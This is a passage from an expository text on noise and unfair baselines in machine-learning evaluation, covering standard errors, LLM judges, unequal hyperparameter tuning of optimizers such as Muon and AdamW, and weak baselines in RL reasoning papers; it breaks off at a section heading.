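A small test leaves a lot to chance even if everyone uses the same version and settings. If a model answers n questions and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is roughly how far the measured accuracy tends to fall from the model's average over an unlimited supply of similar questions. With 30 questions and an accuracy of 40%, it is √(0.4 × 0.6/30), or about 8.9 points. The standard error of the difference between two such independent results is √(8.9² + 8.9²), or about 12.6 points. A gap would have to reach about 25 points, or more than seven questions, to fall outside the range that chance produces 95% of the time. With 500 questions and accuracies near 85%, the standard error of the difference is 2.3 points, and a gap of 4.4 points would be enough.

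The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several questions wrong. Allowing for this tripled the standard error.

The formula also combines two sources of chance, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates. Prediction noise arises because a model may answer the same question differently each time, and data noise arises because the benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have contained. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the prediction noise. In an example of Miller's, the model's chances of success on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For 30 such questions, the standard error is 9.1 points after one run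 and 5.8 after ten, and more runs cannot bring it below 5.3. Someone who cares only about those 30 questions can ignore the data noise, but most people use a test to learn about a wider ability.

### Mathematics scores under different settings

In early 2025, many teams were training small language models to reason about mathematics, and they often tested them on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions from an American school competition. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) shows how the teams' test settings varied. The limit on answer length ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words), and the number of answers averaged per question ranged from 1 to 64. The teams also used at least seven software packages.

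Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and the 40 questions of AMC 2023, changing one setting at a time. Two of the settings were temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely token, and top_p, which excludes the least likely tokens.

| Setting | Values compared | Largest change in accuracy |
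|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 15 points |
| top_p | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 8 points |
| Hardware | Five computer clusters | 8 points (AIME 2024) |
| Testing software | lighteval and evalchemy | 4.5 points (AIME 2024) |

Higher temperatures tended to raise scores but also made them vary more from run to run. A low limit on response length hurt accuracy because it cut off long solutions before the answer. Models did best when the prompt included mathematical instructions and used the chat format they had learned in training, and worse with neither.

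Changing only the seed also changed the scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues report a standard deviation between runs of 5 to 15 points, but in their final results it is mostly between 3 and 7 points on AIME 2024 and never above 9 on any test. The 5-to-15-point range may instead be the gap between the best and worst runs.

Chance probably also explains part of the hardware and software effects. The model whose score moved by 8 points between clusters belongs to a family with a standard deviation of about 6 points per run. If each cluster's score was an average of ten runs, five such averages would typically spread over about 4 points even on identical hardware. The 4.5-point difference between the two software packages comes from one model, with three runs on each package. The other model tested scored 26.6 with both.

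### Which gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models on the same software and hardware, choosing the best temperature and top_p for each, to find out which published gains were real. They averaged ten runs on the AIME and AMC questions and three on the larger tests. They also added AIME 2025, which came out too late for most of the teams to use while developing their methods.

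Many of the models started as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on solutions written by a much larger one. They were then trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The table gives the starting model's accuracy and the gain or loss for six models trained from it.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
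| Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% | 71.5% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 | −1.0 | +3.5 | +0.2 |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 | +0.4 | +1.5 | −0.8 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| II-Thought | +3.3 | +1.7 | +8.0 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 | +4.7 | +7.3 | +3.0 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | +8.0 | +4.7 | +2.9 |

Almost nothing remained of the gains of about 10 to 15 points that the Open-RS team had reported. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR made robust, significant progress. They found modest gains for FastCuRL and II-Thought, but these did not carry over well to AIME 2025.

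This verdict is somewhat harsh. It rests partly on the new models' averages lying within the range of the starting model's individual runs, but an average of ten runs is about three times as precise as a single run. STILL-3's lead of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 times the standard error implied by the variation between runs. It is probably a real improvement on those 30 questions, though the much smaller lead on AIME 2025 suggests that it is not general. FastCuRL and DeepScaleR differ by 3.3 points on AIME 2025, which is equivalent to one question.

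Gains over less heavily tuned starting models held up better. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, producing a model called Oat-Zero. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, which had learned from worked examples and other training, reached 82.9%, so comparing Oat-Zero only with the untuned model makes the new method look more useful than it is. The ranking reversed on AIME 2024, where Oat-Zero scored 28.0% and the instruction-tuned version 15.7%. Oat-Zero's gain over the untuned model was 7.3 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.1 on AIME 2025.

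Models trained to imitate the written solutions of stronger models did best. For example, OpenThinker's training raised its starting model's score from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025. These gains are much too large for the usual differences in settings to explain.

### Comparing models question by question

When two models answer the same questions, much of the chance variation affects both and cancels out. A hard set of questions lowers both scores. To take advantage of this, one subtracts the two models' results on each question and calculates the standard error from those differences. Miller shows that the variance of the gap then becomes

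paired variance = unpaired variance − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)/n

where x_A and x_B are the two models' chances of answering a given question correctly. The covariance is positive if the models tend to find the same questions hard, as they usually do. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that the paired method can sometimes detect differences several times smaller than the unpaired one.

Published averages don't contain the information this requires. Suppose model A answers 400 of 500 questions correctly and model B answers 415, so a paper reports 80.0% and 83.0%. Both of the invented cases below fit those numbers.

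| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 395 | 340 |
| Only A right | 5 | 60 |
| Only B right | 20 | 75 |
| Both models wrong | 80 | 25 |
| Standard error of the 3-point gap | 1.0 point | 2.3 points |

In case 1, the gap is three times its standard error, so B is almost certainly better on questions of this kind. In case 2, chance could easily have produced the gap. A reader who knows only the averages has to use the unpaired formula, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points, and can't tell in either case whether B is better.

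Miller therefore asks authors to publish the score difference between each pair of models, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores. These figures are enough to compare the models within a paper, but the makers of a later model need the earlier models' results on every question to compare theirs. Hochlehnert and colleagues released results of this kind, along with their code and prompts.

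If two papers used different questions, only the unpaired formula is available. It works when both sets are random samples from the same collection, but not when one set was chosen for a particular property, as the MACHIAVELLI games were.

### When a language model does the scoring

Many benchmarks use tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing an essay, giving advice or writing code. Researchers often have another language model, called the judge, score each response, so the judge and its instructions become part of the scoring settings. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimates the smallest difference such benchmarks can detect and compares it with the gains that papers report.

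For the first part, nine judges marked responses from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5, three times each. The questions came from three public benchmarks, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and from a set of Anand's own, which used a slightly different group of systems. The error variance of a system's average mark is

σ²_si/n_i + σ²_sj/n_j + σ²_sij/(n_i n_j) + σ²_e/(n_i n_j n_r)

Here n_i is the number of questions, n_j the number of judges and n_r the number of repeated runs. The first term accounts for systems doing relatively better on some questions than on others, and the second for some judges favouring some systems. The third covers combinations of these two effects, and the last covers random variation between runs. The smallest detectable difference between two systems is 1.96 times the square root of twice the sum of these terms.

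Adding questions shrinks every term except the second, because a judge's bias toward one system's style persists across questions. Only adding judges can average it out. On MT-Bench with one judge, the smallest detectable difference is 0.63 points with 30 questions and 0.54 with the full 80. Across the four question sets, at their usual sizes, it ranges from 0.41 to 1.24 points.

For the second part, Anand sampled 320 of 628 papers and found 227 that compare systems using a judge. Those papers contained 157 usable claims of improvement, 60 of which could be converted to the 0-to-5 scale. The median claimed improvement was 0.28 points, below the smallest measured floor.

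Most of the 60 claims come from benchmarks whose floor nobody has measured, so Anand's estimate that 60% to 73% of the claims fall below the floors of the public benchmarks is an upper bound. The only direct comparison is for MT-Bench, where the 17 claims had a median of 0.17 points and all were below the floor.

The floors may be too high for current practice, because the nine judges included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. They also test a demanding claim, that a different judge would agree the new system is better. A paper that claims only that one judge prefers its system does not have to meet that standard, but readers usually take such a result as evidence of better responses.

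The judge's instructions also matter. Anand scored the same MT-Bench questions with a general marking scheme and with the benchmark's own, which uses a scale from 1 to 10 and supplies reference answers for some questions. Differences between systems accounted for 4.8% of the variation in marks under the general scheme and 8.4% under the benchmark's own. Two papers could use different schemes and both report an "MT-Bench score", and converting the scores to the same scale would not make them equivalent.

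Judges agree much better when they pick the better of two responses shown side by side, but the order of the responses then affects the result. In Anand's test, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first than when it came second. The median improvement among 53 published win-rate claims was 7.0 points, so a team that always puts its own system first could get a gain of that size from the order alone.

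## Baselines tuned less than the new method

Even when two methods use the same training examples and test set, the gain may come from differences in hyperparameter tuning. Researchers want a new method to work, so they often try many configurations of it but run the baseline with default settings or settings from an older paper. The tuning term of the reported gain includes any advantage from the larger search.

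### How a larger search raises the best score

Suppose a researcher tries n configurations at random and keeps the one with the highest score. Let V be the score of a single random configuration. The best of the n scores is at most v only if all n of them are, and because the draws are independent, the probability of this is P(V ≤ v)^n. In the same way, the probability that the best score is below v is P(V < v)^n. The difference between the two is the probability that the best score is exactly v. Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, multiply each possible score by this probability and add up the results:

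expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

For example, suppose a method has only three configurations, which score 70, 80 and 90. A single random try averages 80. With two independent tries, the best score is 70 with probability 1/9, 80 with probability 3/9 and 90 with probability 5/9, so the same method averages 84.4.

If the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 1, the expected best score rises like this:

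| Configurations tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 |
| 5 | 81.2 |
| 10 | 81.5 |
| 50 | 82.2 |
| 100 | 82.5 |

A method tuned with 50 tries therefore scores about 1.1 points higher than the same method tuned with 5. This difference is the tuning term in the earlier invented comparison of methods A and B. Another 50 tries add only about 0.3 points, so unequal tuning matters most when the baseline got very few tries.

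The formula needs only the scores from a search that researchers have already run, so they can draw the whole curve without running more experiments. Card and colleagues did this for two classifiers that judge the sentiment of film reviews, with 50 random configurations of each. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had higher expected accuracy than a neural network for budgets of fewer than 10 configurations, but lower for larger budgets. They also compared three ways of representing words in such a classifier. The simplest was best with less than two hours of computing. With between about six hours and a day, it was better to add a pre-trained language model and leave its weights unchanged, and with ten days it was better to train those weights too. An earlier paper's advice to leave the weights unchanged therefore holds only for a certain range of budgets.

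They also used such curves to estimate how much tuning went into published results. One paper's result would have taken about 18 days of GPU time, which the paper did not report. In another case, the budget for the baselines seemed too small.

The formula assumes independent random draws, so it doesn't describe a search by hand, in which each try depends on the last. It also can't predict what would happen with more tries than the researchers made. Near the end of the curve, its estimates are slightly low because it allows the same configuration to be drawn more than once. For the three invented configurations, it gives 86.7 at n = 3, although trying all three would find the 90.

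### Lucky runs and better settings

How much of the 1.1-point gain remains when someone repeats the experiment depends on why the scores differ. If all the configurations are equally good and the scores differ only because of the seeds, the best of 50 runs scores 82.2, but repeating it with a new seed gives 80 on average, so the gain was due to luck and disappears.

If the scores differ because of the hyperparameters, the chosen configuration will score about 82.2 again when rerun, and the gain will persist. However, the gain comes from the tuning, since the baseline might have improved just as much with an equally large search.

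In most searches, scores vary with both the seed and the hyperparameters. If both kinds of variation are normally distributed, re-running the best configuration with new seeds keeps, on average, a share of its advantage equal to the hyperparameters' share of the variance. If seeds and hyperparameters each account for half the variance, the best of 50 still scores 82.2 at first, but re-runs average 81.1.

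Even if a paper averages ten runs of each method and reports narrow error bars, the whole gain can come from trying more hyperparameter settings for the new method than for the baseline.

### Choosing the best of many prompts

A configuration may also win because it happens to suit the questions used to choose it, and its score on those questions is then too high. This is often called the winner's curse. Researchers avoid it by choosing the configuration on validation data and reporting its score on separate test data.

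Tuning a language model baseline often means searching over prompts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, 2026) tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They used random search and DSPy, a program for optimising prompts, each with four budgets. They then tested each shortlist of prompts on new questions and compared several ways of reporting the result. The common practice is to report the highest score on the shortlist.

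| Subject and search method | Excess of the highest score over the reference | Excess with separate questions for choosing and scoring | Correct verdicts from the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 points | 2.25 points | 21 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 points | 0.67 points | 33 of 44 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 points | 1.17 points | 15 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 points | 0.08 points | 40 of 44 |

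The question in each case was whether tuning beats the model's default prompt. Going by the highest score gave the right answer in only 109 of 176 cases, or 62%.

These figures overstate the winner's curse. They use as their reference the expected accuracy of a rule that picks a prompt at random, with slightly higher odds for better ones, rather than the winning prompt's true accuracy. Under this rule, a prompt with 35% accuracy is only about 5% more likely to be picked than one with 30%, so the reference is close to the average of the shortlist. Part of the excess therefore arises because the winning prompt really is better than average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their figures mix the two effects.

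The third column allows a better estimate. It comes from repeatedly choosing a prompt on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half. The two columns of excesses differ by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is roughly how much reusing the questions inflates the score. This estimate is a little too high, because a prompt chosen on half of the questions will sometimes be worse than one chosen on all of them.

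The choice of reference also affects the study's verdicts. With DSPy and a budget of 1.5 million tokens, the model Yi-1.5 answered 19.6% of the mathematics questions correctly using the default prompt and 21.4% using the highest-scoring prompt. The reference was 19.3%, so the study counts the apparent improvement as a mistake. But prompts chosen and scored on separate questions averaged 21.1%, so the tuning would probably have helped someone who deployed the highest-scoring prompt.

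### What equal tuning could mean

One remedy is to tune both methods equally, but equal tuning can mean several things. Optimizers are a good example. An optimizer is the rule for changing a network's weights after each batch of data. AdamW has long been the standard one for language models, and Muon is a newer alternative that treats the weights as whole matrices instead of adjusting each one separately.

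| Meaning of equal tuning | What both methods get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal trials | The same number of configurations | One method may have more settings to search, or slower runs |
| Equal compute | The same time on the same hardware | The result depends on how efficient the software is |
| Equal search spaces | The same range for each hyperparameter | The best values may lie in different ranges |
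| Shared settings | One configuration | The configuration may suit only one of the methods |

Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tested 23 configurations each of AdamW and Muon on four small tasks, two with language models and two with image classifiers. They then calculated the results for fewer trials. With one configuration drawn at random, Muon's validation loss, averaged over training, was 13.7% higher than with its best configuration, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With five configurations, the gaps were 1.7% for Muon and 0.4% for AdamW. Limited tuning therefore hurts Muon more, even when both optimizers get the same number of trials.

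Akhtar and colleagues point out that the same number of tuning trials can cover a smaller share of the possible settings for one method than for another. If a method has two hyperparameters with three candidate values each, nine trials cover every combination. With four such hyperparameters there are 81 combinations, and nine trials cover only a ninth of them.

Trials can also differ in how long they take. Muon processed data at only 34% to 47% of AdamW's speed in these experiments, so each trial took two to three times as long. In the final comparison, Muon had the lower average loss on all four tasks when both optimizers trained on the same amount of data, but when both trained for the same amount of time, it kept a lead of about 20% on the two image tasks and fell behind AdamW by 3% to 7% on the two language tasks.

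The result of a comparison at equal compute depends on how efficiently each method is implemented, as well as on the method itself. In this implementation, Muon's weight updates took 56% to 70% of the training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW, and a faster implementation could reverse the result on the language tasks.

Giving a baseline and a new method equal compute in the scored run does not mean that both were tuned equally. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents try to improve training code, gives the original code and the agent's version the same hardware and the same twelve hours, so the agent's version can't win by using more computing power in that run. It avoids published scores as baselines because they may come from methods tuned for a different evaluation. But it runs the original code unchanged, so an agent could beat that baseline just by finding better hyperparameters.

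### When one optimizer contains another

*On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) explains why even equal search spaces are not fair. Hyperparameters with the same name can work differently in two optimizers and need quite different values. The paper also uses a mathematical fact to show when a search has been too narrow.

Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, keeps a running estimate of the size of each weight's recent gradients. It divides each weight's step by this estimate plus a small constant, ε, originally added to prevent division by zero. If ε is much larger than the estimate, every weight has nearly the same divisor. With a suitably rescaled learning rate, Adam then behaves like an older optimizer called momentum, which becomes plain gradient descent when its extra setting is zero.

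Adam contains momentum as a special case, and momentum contains gradient descent. With an unlimited hyperparameter search, Adam can never do worse than momentum, because the search could find values that make Adam behave like momentum. If an experiment shows Adam doing clearly worse, the researchers haven't searched widely enough.

Earlier studies had reported such losses. One from 2017, which tuned only the learning rate and its decline during training, found that Adam generalised worse than gradient descent on every task tested. Choi and colleagues used the released code to repeat one of these experiments, an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and got the same result. When they also searched over momentum and ε, all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error. On another image task from a 2019 study, a wider search moved Adam from behind momentum to ahead of it.

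Adam's ε defaults to 10⁻⁸, and many papers never change it. Choi and colleagues found best values that spanned ten orders of magnitude across four tasks. Their best result on ImageNet, 77.1% validation accuracy, came from a variant of Adam with ε = 9,475. A search that gave every optimizer the same range of learning rates but left ε at its default would have looked fair and missed this result.

The argument about special cases doesn't cover small tuning budgets, where a more general optimizer may well do worse because it has more settings to tune. Choi and colleagues used 10, 50 or 100 trials per optimizer, and found afterwards that fewer than 20 would often have been enough. But they had already run other experiments to choose good ranges for the settings, and they say the effort behind such ranges cannot easily be quantified. The number of trials a paper reports can therefore leave out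 much of the tuning.

### Why identical settings can be unfair

Some researchers run every method with the same hyperparameters instead of tuning each one separately. *MONA* (2026) compares a new variant of Muon with Muon and two versions of AdamW "under identical settings", and the new variant has the lowest loss. Identical settings make it easy to tell what differs between the runs, but they may suit one method better than another.

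Wen, Hall and colleagues found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) that even similar optimizers can need very different settings. The best value of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion. Using either value for both optimizers would favour the one it suits.

What a comparison shows depends on which method the settings were tuned for. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests Muon with learning rates tuned for AdamW, and describes the results as a lower bound on what Muon could do. That is reasonable, and it makes the case for Muon stronger if Muon wins anyway, but a loss would show little. If the settings were tuned for the new method instead, the baseline's score is the lower bound, and a win for the new method is weaker evidence.

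None of these rules is fair in every case. A better approach is to tune each method separately until further trials bring almost no improvement. Choi and colleagues also checked that the best values were not at the edge of the search range, because a best value there would suggest that better ones lay outside it. Such searches take a lot of computing. *Variance-Adaptive Muon*, a 2026 paper on two variants of Muon, reports that its computing budget did not allow a broad search of a rival optimizer's settings on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. AlgoPerf, a shared benchmark for training methods, instead fixes the tuning rules in advance.

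### Ten optimizers against a well-tuned AdamW

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers in one of the most thorough searches of this kind. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, yet few developers had switched. The team suspected that the AdamW baselines in those papers were poorly tuned.

They measured speed by the amount of text a model needs. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens to reach the loss that another optimizer reaches with 10 billion, the speedup is 1.4. To calculate this, they fitted a curve to AdamW's results for each model size:

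L(D) = α × D^(−B) + β

Here L is the final loss, D is the number of training tokens, and α, B and β are constants. The curve shows how many tokens AdamW would need to reach a given loss. The models had 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Most runs used one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

The tuning had three phases:

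1. For each optimizer, the team changed one hyperparameter at a time, tried a whole grid of values, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They went through the hyperparameters repeatedly until nothing helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and data, none with more than about 500 million parameters.
2. They identified the hyperparameters whose best values change with model size or the amount of data, and tuned only those for six more combinations. For Muon this was just the learning rate, while for AdamW it was the learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size.
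3. They fitted a formula to the best values from these 12 combinations and used it to predict good settings for larger runs, including those with 1.2 billion parameters.

In one example from the first phase, AdamW started with a loss of 3.298. A longer warm-up, the period at the start when the learning rate rises, lowered it to 3.282, and a smaller batch size lowered it to 3.263.

The baselines were weak, as suspected. Many papers had taken their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. For a model with about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in this recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. That speedup is as large as most of those claimed for new optimizers.

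No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, all work on whole matrices. Their speedup was largest for the smallest model and fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where it no longer improved results on other tasks. With the most data, the AdamW model averaged 67.15% on ten language benchmarks and the Muon model 66.98%. The paper that introduced Soap used a separately tuned baseline, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

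The ranking also depended on when in training Wen and colleagues compared the optimizers. The learning rate usually falls towards the end of training, and the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times as it does. A method that is ahead halfway through may finish behind, so they recommend comparing only finished runs. Muon was the best optimizer with one to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but Soap and a third matrix-based method, Kron, overtook it with eight times or more.

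The results for the largest models are less certain than the rest because their settings came from the fitted formula. The team checked these settings with a full search only for AdamW with the smallest amount of data, where they came within 0.003 of the best loss. If the formula works less well for Muon, Muon's speedup at this size could be somewhat higher than 1.1.

Counting tokens makes the matrix-based optimizers look faster than they are, because each of their steps takes longer. According to Wen and colleagues, a good implementation can keep the extra computation below 10%. But a step that takes 10% longer would cancel a token speedup of 1.1.

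### Disagreements about Muon

A study by Semenov and colleagues, which appeared at about the same time, ranked Mars, a refinement of AdamW, ahead of Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to batch size. Semenov's team tuned its smaller models most carefully, with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, whereas Wen's team used at least 400,000. Mars is designed to reduce the noise in weight updates, so it should help more with small batches, which are noisier. Semenov's team also carried over lower learning rates from its smaller experiments to its larger models. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one side of the disagreement, and Wen and colleagues describe their investigation as initial.

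Work from 2026 supports the modest figure for plain Muon but not the idea that newer optimizers must lose their advantage as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again finds a speedup of about 10% for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, though it uses the same baseline setting as the first study and so isn't a fully independent check. A new variant, which keeps the size of each weight matrix fixed, was 20% to 30% faster than AdamW, and its lead grew with longer training. The variant also reached a lower loss than AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but the researchers chose the hyperparameters for both runs by hand.

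Plain Muon may also do better at scale than Wen and colleagues expect from their fitted curves, which put it slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Akhtar and colleagues cite large studies from 2025 and 2026 that report good results for it, and the developers of the large language model Kimi K2 trained their model with a variant of Muon.

### Earlier fields that re-tuned their baselines

Researchers in other fields had found the same problem several years earlier. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a search with one photograph of a bird finds others of the same species. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) compared training objectives from 2006 to 2019. Papers often claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, the method from 2006.

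Musgrave and colleagues used the same network for every method and gave each one 50 rounds of automatic tuning. The old method did far better than the literature suggested.

| Dataset | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB200) | 67.2% | 67.3% |
| Cars (Cars196) | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| Products (SOP) | 73.3% | 76.1% |

Each score is the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class. The conclusion that the methods perform similarly is fair for birds but a little harsh for the other two datasets, where gains of 3 to 4 points remain.

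Several faults had exaggerated progress. Some papers compared a new method on a stronger network with old methods on a weaker one. Most had no validation set and chose their settings on the test data, so the winner's curse inflated the published scores. Many also repeated low baseline scores that seem to come from a 2016 paper. That paper ran the triplet loss, another older method, with a margin of 1, although the best value tends to be about 0.1.

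In their re-run, Musgrave and colleagues tuned the settings of each training objective but kept the network's learning rate and the batch size the same for all of them. Any objective that needed other values was at a disadvantage.

Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) also tuned those settings in *Tune It or Don't Use It*. They compared an ordinary image classifier with eight specialised methods on six datasets with little training data, usually about 50 images per class. Each method got 100 to 250 trials per dataset. The ordinary classifier averaged 67.9%, better than every specialised method except Harmonic Networks, which averaged 68.7%.

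They also compared their scores with published ones for the same kind of network and a similar amount of data. The published baselines scored about 6, 12 and 18 points lower than theirs. The scores for the new methods were much closer, which suggests that the original authors had tuned the new methods and neglected the baselines. For Deep Hybrid Networks, one of these methods, a published gain of about 8 points became a deficit of 4.

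This comparison is approximate, because the papers used different random samples of training images. The re-run may also have favoured the baseline slightly, since Brigato and colleagues used the baseline to choose the number of trials and the length of training for every method. For one of the seven losing methods, they could test only part of the design, because its paper described the rest too vaguely. But these problems are unlikely to explain gaps of 12 or 18 points.

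### Slow solvers, naive kernels and weak chemistry baselines

A baseline can also be weak because the researchers picked a poor method. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews papers that use neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow. Standard solvers divide space into a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Neural networks are attractive because they might be faster.

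McGreivy and Hakim propose two rules for a fair comparison. The methods must have either equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard solver must be an efficient one for that equation. Papers often break the first rule by timing a very accurate solver against a less accurate network. McGreivy and Hakim note that this kind of comparison could make a method appear orders of magnitude faster than itself, because a solver also runs faster on a coarser grid.

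Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule. McGreivy and Hakim then used stronger baselines to repeat the comparisons from ten papers, and the standard solver did better in seven. One claimed speedup fell from 1,000 times to 7 times, and a method reported as 12 times faster than the standard solver was 35 to 500 times slower.

The 79% figure depends on the reviewers' judgement of which solvers are efficient, though they gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure. The ten repeated comparisons are stronger evidence, but most came from frequently cited papers on simple problems, so the share of reversals may not hold for the whole field. Papers with fair baselines tended to report smaller improvements, so a very large speedup is a reason to check the baseline.

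Less-tuned baselines also inflate gains when AI agents do the tuning. In *AutoTuneBench*, Chen (2026) let language models rewrite GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a network's calculations on a graphics processor. The best version of one kernel was 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft but only 2.03 times as fast as the fair baseline that the search was meant to improve, so the choice of baseline changes the speedup by a factor of about five.

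Chen also compared the language model with a simpler search that made random changes. On tasks where any competent attempt quickly reaches the hardware's limit, the random search found an equally fast kernel, but the language model produced usable versions more often, in 11 to 14 of 20 attempts compared with 3 of 20. A paper that reported only how much faster the final kernel was than the first draft would have credited the model with a gain that random search could match.

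A new method can appear to produce gains that actually come from established techniques missing from the baseline. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) starts its automated search from an established set of techniques for predicting how drugs behave in the body. These techniques alone beat a simpler baseline on 19 of 22 tasks. For a drug's half-life, the rank correlation between predicted and true values rose from 0.14 to 0.40. If the paper had compared its search with the simpler baseline, these gains would have looked like results of the search.

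### Has an old baseline already had its tuning?

Equal tuning budgets are arguably unfair to a new method. Thousands of people have used AdamW for years, and its usual settings reflect what they learned. A new method has no such settings to start from, so a larger search for it may only make up the difference.

This objection has some merit. Choi and colleagues describe the ranges that researchers search as the product of their community's experience. Muon's greater losses with few trials also fit the objection, though they could equally mean that Muon is more sensitive to its settings, however well people know it. Someone choosing an optimizer today benefits from AdamW's long history, so it would make no sense to ignore that history.

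But experience helps only if it comes from similar problems. Many researchers had used the well-known GPT-3 recipe for AdamW, yet training a small model with it took up to twice as long as necessary. Brigato and colleagues found the same problem with small datasets. On their version of CIFAR-10 with 50 images per class, tuning raised accuracy from about 46% with typical default settings to about 58%. The defaults came from work with much larger datasets, where the network needs less help to avoid memorising its training images.

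A baseline's long history also helps only if researchers use the improvements it produced. Mathematicians and engineers have spent decades improving solvers for fluid equations, but many of the papers that McGreivy and Hakim reviewed used slow ones as baselines. The objection therefore justifies a smaller search for the baseline only when that search starts from settings that others have tuned for nearly the same model, data and budget. Even then, a few extra trials around those settings would show whether they are still good.

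## Baselines weakened by bugs or poor scoring settings

A baseline can score too low even when its hyperparameters are reasonable. A bug in the training code may keep the model from learning as much as it should, or the scoring settings may understate its ability. Both problems are well documented in research on reasoning in language models.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to imitate examples, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead rewards the model for solutions it generates, usually when the final answer is correct. The baseline for a new RL method is often the base model, which has had only pre-training.

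Base models are easy to underestimate because pre-training teaches them to continue text, so they may not state a final answer, or may repeat themselves until they reach the output limit. RL tends to remove these habits quickly, because an answer that the scoring program can't read earns no reward. Testing both models with identical settings doesn't solve the problem, since those settings can lower the base model's score far more than the trained model's.

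### Seven reinforcement learning papers

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published an essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, about seven widely shared RL papers. Several reported large gains from very little information. One trained a model on a single mathematics problem, and three rewarded models for confidence in their own answers. Another, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 28.8 points with rewards for correct answers.

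The essay compares each paper's score for the base model with scores published by Qwen's developers or by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported a base score well below the published one. *Spurious Rewards* reported about 49% on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%. With a baseline of 64.3%, the gain from random rewards would have been about 6 points instead of 21, and the gain from rewarding the expected answer format, whether or not the answer was right, would have been about 1 point instead of 16. In several other cases, the trained model scored below the published score of its base model.

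Chandak and colleagues suggest four main causes of low baseline scores: prompts in a format that doesn't suit the model, scoring programs that fail to find the model's answer, an unsuitable sampling temperature, and different limits on output length. They argue that if better settings can produce the same improvement without training, RL may have taught the model little more than how to take the test.

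These causes are partly guesses, because the essay relied on the settings each paper described and did not involve running the models. Some of Qwen's official scores came from prompts with a few worked examples, while some of the papers tested their trained models without examples. The essay concedes that this comparison is not entirely fair, but argues that a trained model should at least beat a baseline that needs no further training.

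### A disputed score of 49%

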